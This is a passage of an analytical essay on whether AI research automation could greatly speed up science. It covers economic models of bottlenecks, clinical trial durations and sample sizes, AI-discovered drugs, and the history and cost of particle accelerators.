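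This is good evidence that a weak member holds back a team, but a slow machine differs from a weak colleague. Jones acknowledges in a footnote that the study varied people rather than machines and says that the same principle applies, but it might not. A famous scientist may put less effort into a paper with unknown co-authors, which would make the weaker members look like a bottleneck when they were not. Scientists also choose their co-authors, usually people with a similar citation record, so the mixed teams that reveal θ may be unusual in other ways.

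A value of θ that fits the range of human talent may also not hold far outside it. Citation records differ a great deal between people, but the model applies the same θ to infinitely productive machines.

Jones also draws evidence from tools. He estimates that inverting the matrix for one large regression, a statistical calculation central to empirical economics, would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much. In his talk he conceded that nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, but said he saw no radical break when statistical software arrived.

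How much we can infer about θ from this example depends on how large a part of research calculation was. Suppose it took 10 per cent of economists' spending before computers. With θ at −1, making it free would speed up the field by only 1.23 times, which nobody would notice. With θ at zero, a ten-million-fold improvement in calculation would have sped up the field fivefold, which somebody probably would have noticed. The example is therefore evidence against easy substitution, but we cannot use it to tell whether θ is −1 or −1/2, and that difference could determine whether the possible speed-up is eighteenfold or 79-fold.

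In the same talk, Jones pointed out that the computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while total productivity across the economy has roughly tripled. Farming has also become vastly more efficient, but a restaurant meal still needs a cook and a waiter, much as it did 50 years ago. As computing and food become cheap, spending shifts towards the things that are hard to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Jones expects the same pattern in research, with experimentation as the bottleneck if AI becomes very good at producing ideas.

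The comparison with the economy has a weakness, because computers could do only a narrow range of work for most of those five decades. An automatic discoverer would take over nearly all the thinking in research, so its effect need not resemble that of a faster calculator. By Jones's own reasoning, taking over more tasks matters much more than doing a few better. People who expect a great acceleration can accept the evidence from past tools that improving one task is not enough.

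The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) raises a difficulty in a published comment on Jones's paper. As Jones reports her argument, computers transformed some of the most important tasks in particle physics, but the share of important tasks done by people stayed high. New tools can create new work for people, so the share left to automate does not necessarily shrink as machines improve. For instance, a detector that records far more collisions needs people to decide which ones to keep and to check that it was working.

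An automatic discoverer could do much of that new work itself, since deciding and checking are largely intellectual. Hall's point applies more strongly to physical work. If thinking took very little time and effort, scientists would want many more measurements, including kinds that no existing instrument can make.

### Changing the work

Both Amdahl's Law and Jones's ceilings are based on how people do research now. Those who expect larger gains say that scientists would reorganise their work around whatever had become easy to do.

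In computer science, the standard version of this reply is Gustafson's Law (1988). John Gustafson observed that people with a faster computer tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, contrasts this law with Amdahl's Law.

If a scientist spends half of each week thinking and half in the laboratory, making her thinking 100 times faster lets her finish her usual projects 1.98 times as fast, according to Amdahl's Law. Gustafson's Law applies if she instead keeps the same timetable and does 100 times as much thinking in her half of the week, so that she does 50.5 times as much work in total. The two figures, 1.98 and 50.5, are the harmonic and arithmetic averages of 1 and 100.

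The right figure depends on what the extra thinking is for. If she can use it to prove theorems or find new results in data others have already collected, much of it will count as output. If she has to test every new idea in her own laboratory, she will have a long list of untested ideas and hardly any more findings than before. A field can therefore raise its θ by changing the questions it asks, but it may then neglect the ones people most want answered, such as whether a drug is safe.

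*The Novelty Bottleneck* itself expresses doubt about the extent of this. In its model, human judgment about whatever is new in a task is the slow part, so extra AI agents let people handle more routine problems without exploring new ones any faster. An automatic discoverer would by definition supply that judgment. Physical work would still be slow, and the overall speed would depend on whether the discoverer could arrange to need less of it.

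The gains from doing so could be large. If machines do every human task and equipment keeps its sixth of spending, the ceiling is 36. Making all the equipment twice as productive would double the ceiling to 72. If the discoverer instead found a way to do without half of the physical tasks, the ceiling would quadruple to 144, because the laboratory could spend its whole budget on the remaining half. On these assumptions, a hundredfold speed-up requires only that the physical tasks AI cannot improve shrink from a sixth of the original spending to a tenth.

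This is the best reply to Jones's numbers, and it fits Amodei's expectation that AI would learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. It is a much weaker argument for a sudden jump. Before relying on results from cells, researchers would have to compare them with results from animals or patients across many drugs, and those comparisons are slow physical experiments. The ceiling of 144 also assumes that laboratories can move their money freely. If they cannot, the ceiling after halving the physical tasks is only 12.

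### More ideas or better ones

Other economists describe research in a way that has no ceiling of this type. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, treat it as a search through enormous numbers of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests. In their model, the productivity of science is a product:

productivity = question generation × idea generation × experimental design × testing

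Because the stages multiply, a tenfold improvement in any one of them makes the whole ten times as productive, even if the others stay the same. A hundredfold gain would require only about a 3.2-fold improvement in each of the four. A bottleneck still lowers total output, but improving the other stages always raises it.

In their example, a team searches for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. The team notices that no known drug does this, uses existing knowledge to decide what types of molecule might work, designs particular candidates and tests them physically. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 binds. If AI improved the designs so that one in 100 did, the laboratory would find ten times as many useful molecules without running more tests.

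Jones's model and this one can therefore both be right, but about different improvements. If AI only produces more candidates, they wait for the laboratory, and testing limits the pace of research. If AI produces better candidates, it raises the number of findings per experiment, one of the three factors whose product gives research output.

The model also shows how a small improvement in search could greatly increase the supply of ideas. With 20 existing ideas, there are 1,048,575 ways to combine one or more of them, and each additional idea doubles the number. Agrawal and colleagues assume that scientists can search only a tiny part of this space. They represent the difficulty with a number, ϕ, which is close to zero when having more possible combinations hardly helps. With ϕ at zero and 100 existing ideas, the effective search space contains about 69 combinations. If better search raised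 ϕ to 0.1, the space would contain 10,230, almost 150 times as many.

Agrawal and colleagues do not predict explosive growth. They say models of this sort can easily produce it, and they choose their assumptions to avoid it. They would consider it transformational if economic growth doubled from 2 to 4 per cent a year, and they expect human judgment to remain necessary in science for roughly the next ten years. An automatic discoverer would remove the need for that judgment, so their caution about the next decade is little guide to what would happen after one arrived.

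But the limit on findings per experiment still applies to their product. Perfect designs could multiply the yield of each test a thousandfold where one molecule in 1,000 binds, but only tenfold where one in ten already does.

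## How long experiments take, and which can run at the same time

A well-designed test can take as long to run as a poor one. A wheat breeder who plants a new variety has to wait a growing season to see how much it yields, and that season is the experiment's latency. Planting 500 varieties at once gives 500 results in the same season. This raises throughput, the number of experiments completed per year, but doesn't change latency. If the breeder then wants to cross the best plants and grow their offspring, the second planting has to wait for the first harvest, however much land is available. This constraint is called serial dependence.

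### Rounds of thinking and testing

Suppose a project takes n rounds. In each round, a researcher spends time T designing an experiment and interpreting its result, and time E waiting for the experiment to run.

project time = n × (T + E)

If thinking becomes instantaneous, the project takes n × E, and Amdahl's Law reduces to:

speed-up = n × (T + E) / (n × E) = 1 + T/E

The speedup from faster thinking doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If each round takes three months of thinking and three months of experiments, instant thinking makes the project twice as fast, whether it has two rounds or twenty.

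Projects with quick experiments gain much more from faster thinking. In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer recalls working decades ago on oximetry catheters, thin tubes that measure oxygen in the blood. He took about a day to design an experiment, an hour to run it in a bath of oxygenated fluid and another day to analyse the result. That is 16 working hours of thinking for one hour of testing, so instant thinking would have made the work 17 times as fast. He often spent a further day looking for his boss to discuss the results, and saving that day too would have made the work 25 times as fast.

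The 17-fold gain was possible only because Meyer's bath stood idle for 16 of every 17 working hours. Once a bath is in constant use, a laboratory that wants more tests has to buy another one. Meyer believes equipment has now replaced thinking as the constraint, and he points to A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory that worked through 58 target materials in 17 days, or three to four a day.

In the model, a better thinker needs as many rounds as a worse one, which is probably too pessimistic. The model also leaves out delays outside thinking and testing. Blekhman reports that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it comes at all, and that ethics approvals and data-sharing agreements can each add many months.

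These waits can slow a project more than the thinking does. A project that waits 15 months for a grant and then goes through three rounds, each with three months of thinking and three months of experiment, would take 33 months. Instant thinking would cut this to 24 months, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Shortening the grant wait to one month, with thinking no faster than before, would cut it to 19 months, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Both changes together would cut it to 10 months, a speed-up of 3.3 times.

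A single company can remove some of these waits quickly. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that claims to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. Much of the time saved came from having its own animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby. However, a one-day experiment can detect only effects that appear within a day.

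### How long the waits are

Amodei gives rough estimates of how long biology experiments take, from days for cells to decades for some studies of people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) repeats figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, for the typical length of each drug trial phase. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, measured the time from the first test in a person to approval for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020.

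| Experiment | Time to a result |
|---|---|
| Growing cells or bacteria | Days to weeks |
| Animal experiment | Months or more |
| Phase 1 trial (safety and dose, 20 to 100 people) | Several months |
| Phase 2 trial (first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients) | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3 trial (proof of benefit, 300 to 3,000 patients) | 1 to 4 years |
| First test in a person to approval | 8.3 years (median) |
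| Study of long-term outcomes in people | Up to decades |

Some animal experiments take far longer than the minimum. Blekhman notes that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some diseases appear only once the mice have aged. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long.

Tests of how materials age can take even longer, but engineers often shorten them with heat. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions go twice as fast for every 10 degrees of warming. By that rule, a plastic pipe kept 40 degrees above its normal temperature would age 16 times as fast, so 20 years of aging would take 15 months. This works only if heat damages the plastic in the same way as time does, which engineers have to check against pipes that have aged at normal temperatures.

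### Why drug trials take years

Part of the time in a drug trial is biological. The drug needs time to act, and side effects need time to develop.

Another part is statistical. Patients differ, so researchers need enough of them to tell a real effect from luck. For a trial that compares a treated group with an untreated one, a standard approximation is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

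Here p is the share of untreated patients who suffer the bad outcome and q is the share of treated patients who do. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the drug does nothing.

| Outcome without the drug | Outcome with the drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% die | 45% die | 1,560 |
| 50% die | 10% die | 17 |
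| 1% break a bone within one year | 0.5% do | 4,670 |
| 3% break a bone within three years | 1.5% do | 1,530 |
| 1% break a bone within one year | None do | 780 |

The first two rows support Amodei's claim that trials are large mainly because most drugs barely work. Detecting an effect eight times as large takes about one-ninetieth as many patients.

When the outcome a drug is meant to prevent is rare, a sponsor can shorten the trial by enrolling more patients. To show that a drug halves the rate of broken bones, the sponsor can follow about 9,300 people for one year or 3,100 people for three. A sponsor with more money can therefore run the shorter trial, provided that the drug's benefit appears within a year.

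Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, argues that better drugs will do little to speed up trials. She was responding to Amodei's suggestion in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. She thinks he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to test it. Her main example is osteoporosis, the loss of bone in old age. A rat model predicts so well which osteoporosis drugs will work that 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet because broken bones are rare and unpredictable, each of these trials typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

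Teslo is right that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial, although a stronger effect does. A drug that prevented every fracture would need only about a sixth as many trial patients as one that prevented half. But a new osteoporosis drug usually has to beat the existing treatment, which already prevents some fractures, so even a perfect drug would show a smaller benefit than it would over a placebo.

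Researchers can avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. Regulators call this a surrogate endpoint, and it works much like heating the plastic pipe. AI could propose surrogates quickly, but researchers would still have to show that each one predicts what happens to patients. Getting bone density accepted as a surrogate took 12 years, which Teslo blames largely on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process.

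The remaining delay is administrative. Even the upper ends of the FDA's ranges for the three phases total less than seven years, so a typical drug probably spends a substantial part of its 8.3 years between trials or under review. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA often grants based on a surrogate, took about three years less than others. Drugs that needed more than one round of review took 1.8 years longer. These are correlations, and drugs that qualify for a fast route may differ from the rest in other ways.

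Experience with a disease also seems to speed up development. Vertex took 1,043 days to get its fourth cystic fibrosis drug from the first human test to approval, while each of its first three took over 2,000. The fastest drug in the study, the lung cancer treatment osimertinib, took 984 days. If every drug moved that fast, clinical development would be about three times as fast as it is now.

Recruitment may be getting slower. IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Delays*, a report by an industry vendor, puts median Phase 3 recruitment time at about 18 months, up from about 13. Changes in rules can also speed trials up. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Teslo's industry contacts told her informally that trials there start giving drugs to patients about twice as quickly as in the United States.

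### What AI has shortened so far

In drug development, AI has saved the most time before any patient takes the drug. The best-documented case is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that going from finding the target to naming a drug candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives an average of 12 to 18 months across its projects, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. Both sets of figures come from the company or its employees.

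Rentosertib has moved through its trials at a more ordinary pace. After a first safety trial in 78 healthy people, the company announced results from 71 patients in November 2024 (AJMC, 2024). Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those taking a placebo. The first patients in the Phase 3 trial received doses in September 2026, 22 months after that announcement. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each and should run until the end of 2029. That is more than three years for a one-year treatment, presumably in large part because of the time needed to recruit patients.

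Suppose a typical drug takes 3.25 years to reach the candidate stage and another 8.3 years from its first human test to approval, leaving aside the animal safety tests in between. Cutting the early work to 15 months would make the whole process 1.2 times as fast, or 1.4 times as fast if the early work took no time at all.

KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* cites a McKinsey report that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, but that spending focused on early tasks such as molecule design instead of the main bottlenecks, such as long trials. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) found that total development times had lengthened again, matching the longest of the past decade. Most drugs now reaching the end of development were started before the current AI tools existed, so the longer times are weak evidence about what the tools can do.

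AI could also raise the share of drugs that succeed. Regulators approve about 12 per cent of the candidates that enter trials, according to KSL, and that share has changed little in decades. If every candidate succeeded, the same number of candidates would yield about eight times as many drugs, though each would take as long to develop as before. The gain per trial would be smaller, because every candidate would need a large Phase 3 trial, and many now fail before reaching that stage.

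So far, the signs of higher success come mostly from Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. IQVIA found that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drugs at small firms passed this phase, and a 2024 analysis that City News Service describes put the figure for AI-discovered molecules at 80 to 90 per cent. The same analysis found a 40 per cent success rate in Phase 2 and described it as no better than usual. The financial-data firm PitchBook compared a 40 per cent rate with an industry average of 29 per cent, which suggests an improvement. However, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* notes that AI-focused firms had completed just ten trials. Even if all ten were Phase 2 trials, that would mean four successes instead of the three or so expected at the industry average.

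Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, because too few had finished late-stage development. Some have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, though people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Takeda bought it in December 2022, after a successful Phase 2 trial, as BioPharma Dive reported. Two Phase 3 trials succeeded in December 2025, and more than half of the patients had a 90 per cent improvement on the standard severity score, according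 to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in early 2027, so even for a drug that works this well, more than four years will have passed since the Phase 2 success.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The vaccines against COVID-19 show how far these delays can shrink. Pfizer and BioNTech first injected volunteers in April 2020, and Britain authorised their vaccine that December. Their main trial enrolled about 43,000 people. By the final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group.

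The formula for trial size suggests that about 1,000 people per group would have been enough to detect an effect this large over the same period. The companies enrolled about 20 times as many, which gave them an answer sooner and a better chance of noticing rare side effects. The virus was also spreading fast, so enough people caught it to give a result in under four months.

Companies also overlapped stages that normally follow one another. They prepared for large trials while small ones were still running, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments took on much of the financial risk by ordering in advance, and regulators reviewed data as it came in.

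This suggests a partial answer to Teslo. A company that is 90 per cent sure a drug will pass its current trial can prepare the next one straight away, with only a one-in-ten chance of wasting the money it spends on preparation. Better drug candidates could therefore shorten development even if every trial took as long as before.

Few drugs could be developed as fast as the COVID-19 vaccines. An infection shows within days, while osteoporosis takes years to cause a fracture, and researchers had been working on mRNA and coronaviruses long before 2020. Even the vaccines involved some waiting, because the two Pfizer doses were three weeks apart and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second. Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months in total, which would have required regulators to accept less safety data.

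The 2020 authorisations were for emergency use, and the first full American approval came in August 2021. If every drug took nine months from first human test to approval, development would be about 11 times as fast as the present median. To be a hundred times as fast, it would have to take a month.

### A hundred times as many projects

Total output could still rise a hundredfold without any project getting faster. If laboratories started a hundred times as many projects each year, they would eventually finish a hundred times as many each year.

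The capacity this requires follows from a simple relation that engineers call Little's Law:

projects under way = projects finished per year × years per project

A field that finishes 100 projects a year, each lasting four years, has 400 under way at any time. To finish 10,000 a year, it would need 40,000 under way. If each project took two years instead of four, 20,000 would be enough. Shorter projects therefore reduce the number a field must run at once, as well as bringing results sooner.

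Output would increase only once the additional projects finished. If the field began starting 10,000 four-year projects a year tomorrow, it would still finish only 100 a year for the next four years, and its output would then jump a hundredfold. If the number of new projects rose gradually instead, output would rise just as gradually, four years later.

Differences in how long projects take would spread the increase over time, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a third of all projects take one year, a third take four and a third take ten, and that each group finishes the same number a year. If laboratories started a hundred times as many of each kind at once, annual output would reach 34 times its old level after one year because of the shortest projects alone, then 67 times after four years and 100 times after ten.

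Slow experiments alone therefore delay a jump in research output but don't make it smaller. The forecast holds only if capacity also grows slowly or many projects have to wait for one another's results.

In medicine, the number of patients also limits how many trials can run at the same time. Ren and colleagues estimate that 6.8 in every 100,000 people in the United States develop idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis each year, or roughly 23,000 people. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's would need 32,000 patients. This might be possible, because researchers could recruit in many countries and patients often live for several years after diagnosis, but a large share of all patients would have to take part. For a rarer disease, it would be impossible unless the drugs worked so well that small trials were enough.

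### Whether discoveries depend on one another

In arguing for parallel work, Amodei assumes that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent, though he accepts that some depend on tools or knowledge from earlier ones. His evidence is a list of examples and his own experience as a biologist, and he does not count how many discoveries are of each kind.

Many of his examples do seem independent of each other. Nobody needed CAR-T therapy, which reprograms immune cells to attack cancer, to invent optogenetics, which uses light to make nerve cells fire. They depend more on older work. Biologists found CRISPR by reading bacterial DNA, and companies designed the COVID-19 vaccines from the virus's genetic sequence, so both depended on earlier advances in sequencing.

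Dependence on older work matters little at first, because the older tools already exist. If hundreds of discoveries are possible with today's tools, as Amodei believes, enough researchers could pursue them all at once. This dependence matters much more for a century's worth of progress, because many later discoveries will need tools not yet invented.

With unlimited capacity, the shortest time is the number of steps in the longest chain of discoveries multiplied by the time each step takes. Suppose it takes two years to make a discovery, check it and get it into other laboratories. A chain of five would take ten years, the upper end of Amodei's range for a century of progress. A chain of 20 would take 40 years, however many laboratories there were. Amodei doesn't estimate the length of the chains or the time per step, so his claim is plausible for the first few years of an automatic discoverer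 but much less certain for a whole century of progress.

Ordinary findings, which make up most research output, seem less likely to depend on each other. Thousands of laboratories already work at the same time without waiting for each other's latest results.

A laboratory with spare capacity can also start some experiments without waiting for earlier results. Suppose each experiment gives a yes or a no, and each answer calls for a different follow-up. The laboratory could run every possible follow-up at the same time as the first experiment. Three rounds would then take as long as one, but would need seven experiments (1 + 2 + 4) instead of three. Ten rounds would need 1,023 experiments instead of ten, so the method soon becomes impractical. Meyer describes a milder version, in which free design work makes it worthwhile to test the weaker options as well as the favourite. A follow-up can't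 start early if it needs something physical from the previous round, such as the offspring of a particular mouse or a new microscope.

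## Instruments that must grow: particle accelerators and their opposites

Some experiments have to wait until someone builds the instrument they need, and particle physics is the usual example. Physicists study the smallest parts of matter by smashing particles together. Creating heavier particles takes more energetic collisions, which have usually required a larger machine. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but their theory did not give its mass, and even a cleverer theorist would have had to wait for a machine that could detect it. Physicists found the particle only in 2012, using a ring 27 kilometres round.

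By analogy, an automatic discoverer would quickly produce more theories than anyone could test, then wait decades for the next machine. Amodei notes that particle theorists are already in roughly this position. The analogy supports the forecast only if better thinking could not have made accelerators much smaller or allowed them to be built much sooner, and if other sciences depend on similar instruments.

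### From the first cyclotron to the Large Hadron Collider

Ernest Lawrence thought of the cyclotron at Berkeley in 1929. A magnet keeps charged particles moving in circles while an alternating voltage pushes them forward twice per turn, so they spiral outwards as they speed up. By January 1931 his student M. Stanley Livingston had a working model that fit in one hand. It gave hydrogen ions an energy of 80,000 electronvolts. Larger energies are measured in GeV (a billion electronvolts) and TeV (a thousand GeV).

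| Machine | Size | Energy per beam | Rough cost at the time | Proposal to first data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cyclotron, Berkeley | 11 cm across | 0.00008 GeV | $25 | 1929 to 1931 |
| Bevatron, Berkeley | 40 m across | 6.2 GeV | $9 million | 1947 to 1954 |
| Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), CERN | 26.7 km round | 105 GeV | 1.3 billion Swiss francs | 1976 to 1989 |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN | 26.7 km round | 6,800 GeV | 5 billion Swiss francs | 1984 to 2009 |
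| Future Circular Collider, first stage (FCC-ee), CERN, proposed | 90.7 km round | 183 GeV | 15 billion Swiss francs | 2011 to the late 2040s |

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, LEP collided electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, while the LHC mainly collides protons. Blondel (2026), in *The FCC, half a century on*, traces LEP to a 1976 report and the proposed FCC to discussions he helped start in 2011. The wait between proposal and data has grown from two years to 25 for the LHC, even though the LHC reused LEP's tunnel. It will be over 35 years for the FCC if CERN builds it on schedule.

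### The Livingston plot

In the 1950s Livingston plotted the highest energy that accelerators had reached against the year and found roughly exponential growth. *High Energy Colliders*, a review written before the LHC existed, puts the rise at about 33-fold per decade for six decades. It uses "equivalent beam energy", the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collisions by hitting a stationary target. Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, instead measure the energy of the collisions and find that it grew tenfold per decade until the early 1990s.

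The straight line combines many shorter curves. Each type of machine improved for some years and levelled off, and then a new idea took over. Cyclotrons stopped working well when particles came close to the speed of light, because the particles fell out of step with the voltage. Synchrotrons solved this by strengthening the magnetic field as the particles gained energy. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven showed that magnets of alternating shape could squeeze a beam into a much thinner pipe, so the magnets could be far smaller and cheaper.

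The most valuable idea was to fire two beams at each other. When a proton of 7,000 GeV hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward, and only about 120 GeV is available to make new particles. When two such protons meet head-on, all 14,000 GeV is available. To match that with a stationary target, physicists would need a beam of about 100 million GeV. With the LHC's magnets, that would take a ring about 400,000 kilometres round, ten times the circumference of the Earth.

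This is good evidence against the analogy, because an idea removed the need for a machine that nobody could have built. But the idea took a long time to put into practice. Shiltsev and Zimmermann report that the Norwegian engineer Rolf Wideröe filed a patent for a collider in 1943. The first small colliders ran in the early 1960s, and the first proton collider ran in 1971.

Growth in energy has since slowed greatly, as Shiltsev (2012) also found in *High energy particle colliders*. In 1987 the Tevatron collided particles at about 2 TeV. The LHC now reaches 13.6 TeV, a sevenfold rise in almost four decades. If energy had kept growing tenfold per decade, colliders would now reach about 16,000 TeV. The next energy record may be half a century away. CERN plans to run the electron machine in the new tunnel until about 2070 and then replace it with a 100 TeV proton machine, according to Superinteressante's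 *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026).

Even the straight part of the plot may overstate how fast physics advanced. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that progress should be measured by the logarithm of the energy, because the known particles' masses are spread fairly evenly along a logarithmic scale. By that measure, exponential growth in energy produced only a steady rate of discovery. Bloom and colleagues found something similar for computer chips, where each doubling took more researchers than the last.

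### Why the rings keep growing

A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle, and a faster particle is harder to bend. For particles with the charge of a proton or an electron, the rule is:

momentum (GeV/c) = 0.3 × magnetic field (tesla) × bending radius (metres)

GeV/c is a unit of momentum. For a particle moving at almost the speed of light, its momentum in GeV/c is practically the same number as its energy in GeV. The LHC's magnets have a field of 8.33 tesla and bend the beam with a radius of 2,804 metres:

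0.3 × 8.33 × 2,804 ≈ 7,000 GeV

The bending radius is smaller than the radius of the tunnel because about a third of the ring holds straight sections and other equipment. If the proposed 90.7-kilometre ring had the same proportions, its bending radius would be about 9,500 metres. Magnets as strong as the LHC's could then hold beams of about 24,000 GeV. A 100 TeV collider needs 50,000 GeV in each beam, so its magnets would have to reach 17.5 tesla, about twice the strength of the LHC's. Designers could lower the required strength a little by filling more of the ring with magnets.

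Only the field and the radius can change in this formula, and most of the growth since 1931 has come from the radius. Livingston's first magnet already had a field of about 1.3 tesla. Between his cyclotron and the LHC, the field rose a little more than sixfold, while the bending radius rose about 60,000-fold. Stronger magnets still kept the LHC much smaller than the ring of about 111 kilometres it would have needed with ordinary iron magnets, which reach about 2 tesla. The LHC uses superconducting magnets, whose coils carry huge currents when liquid helium cools them.

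Electron rings have a different problem. A charged particle gives off radiation whenever its path bends, and light particles lose far more energy this way than heavy ones. Shiltsev gives the loss for an electron as:

energy lost per turn (keV) = 88.5 × E⁴ / R

Here E is the energy in GeV, R is the bending radius in metres, and a keV is a thousand electronvolts. Doubling the energy therefore multiplies the loss by 16. At 105 GeV, LEP's electrons lost about 3.5 GeV on every turn, about a thirtieth of their energy, and the two beams together radiated 22 megawatts into the walls. The new collider's electrons would reach 183 GeV. In LEP's tunnel they would lose about 32 GeV per turn, but in a ring 3.4 times as large they would lose 9 to 10 GeV. A proton of the same energy loses about ten trillion times less than an electron, so magnets limit proton rings long before radiation does.

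A straight accelerator avoids both problems, but its particles pass through only once, so it has to be long. Shiltsev describes a three-kilometre one at Stanford whose beam energy roughly tripled because engineers kept improving its power supplies. Better design can therefore get more energy out of an existing tunnel, though in this case the gain took 30 years.

Physicists also need more collisions at higher energies. For electrons and other particles with no known internal parts, the chance that a collision produces the heaviest particle it can make falls with the square of the energy. A collider with ten times the energy therefore needs a hundred times as many collisions to make as many of these particles. Engineers have largely managed this. Shiltsev and Zimmermann report that the collision rate has risen more than a millionfold in 50 years, mostly through cleverer ways of packing and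 focusing the beams.

More collisions are a poor substitute for more energy, however. Shiltsev and Zimmermann give a rough rule for proton colliders:

heaviest particle within reach ∝ (collision energy)^(2/3) × (number of collisions)^(1/6)

To double the mass within reach, physicists need either 2.8 times the energy or 64 times as many collisions.

### The next colliders

In the early 1990s, American physicists began building the Superconducting Super Collider, an 83-kilometre ring under Texas that was to collide protons at 40 TeV, nearly three times the LHC's energy. Its estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to more than $10 billion, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, thinks the United States would probably have found the Higgs boson years earlier if it had finished the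 machine. CERN approved the LHC 14 months after the cancellation and cut about 800 permanent jobs during construction to help pay for it. Canelli attributes the different outcomes to the willingness to see the project through, since the physics was much the same.

FCC-ee, CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, is the furthest advanced of the new projects. CERN's governing council named it the preferred next flagship on 22 May 2026 and aims to decide by 2028 whether to build it (CERN, 2026). The LHC would stop in 2041. Gao (2026), in *CEPC Accelerator EDR Highlights and Collaborations*, expects construction to start in about 2033. Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos* puts the cost at about 15 billion Swiss francs ($19 billion) and the excavation at some 16 million tonnes. It puts the start of operation in the mid-2040s, while Taipei Times (2025) puts it at the end of the 2040s.

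Canelli notes that CERN's current budget would not cover the project. Even much smaller sums are now in dispute. Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two Nobel laureates joined other scientists in condemning Britain's withdrawal of funding for an upgrade to LHCb, one of the LHC's four main detectors.

China has designed a similar machine, the Circular Electron Positron Collider, which Gao prices at 38 billion yuan, or a little over $5 billion. Its designers finished the main technical reports in October 2025, but the government left the collider out of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. According to CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025), they will apply again in 2030 unless Europe has approved its own collider by then, in which case they will try to join the European project. The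 project's leaders wrote in a letter, reproduced in Lou (2026), that their aim of a working machine before 2040 was "no longer achievable".

A muon collider could be much smaller. Muons are like electrons but 207 times as heavy, so they lose nearly two billion times less energy to radiation. Unlike protons, they have no smaller parts to share the energy of a collision. A 10 TeV muon collider about ten kilometres round might create particles roughly as heavy as a 100 TeV proton machine could. But a muon at rest lasts only about two millionths of a second. Fast muons last longer, because time passes more slowly for them, but engineers would still have to create, gather and accelerate them in a fraction of a second. Nobody has built such a collider. A task force of American physicists estimated in 2022 that one would cost $12 billion to $18 billion and take more than 25 years to produce its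 first results.

### How much of the wait is thinking

An automatic discoverer could shorten some of these waits. FCC-ee was first discussed in 2011, and construction is due to start 22 years later, in 2033. Construction would take roughly another 14 years, and CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives 15 years for the planned measurements. If everything before construction had taken no time, the first data would have come after 14 years instead of 36 (2.6 times as fast), and the whole programme would have taken 29 years instead of 51 (1.8 times as fast).

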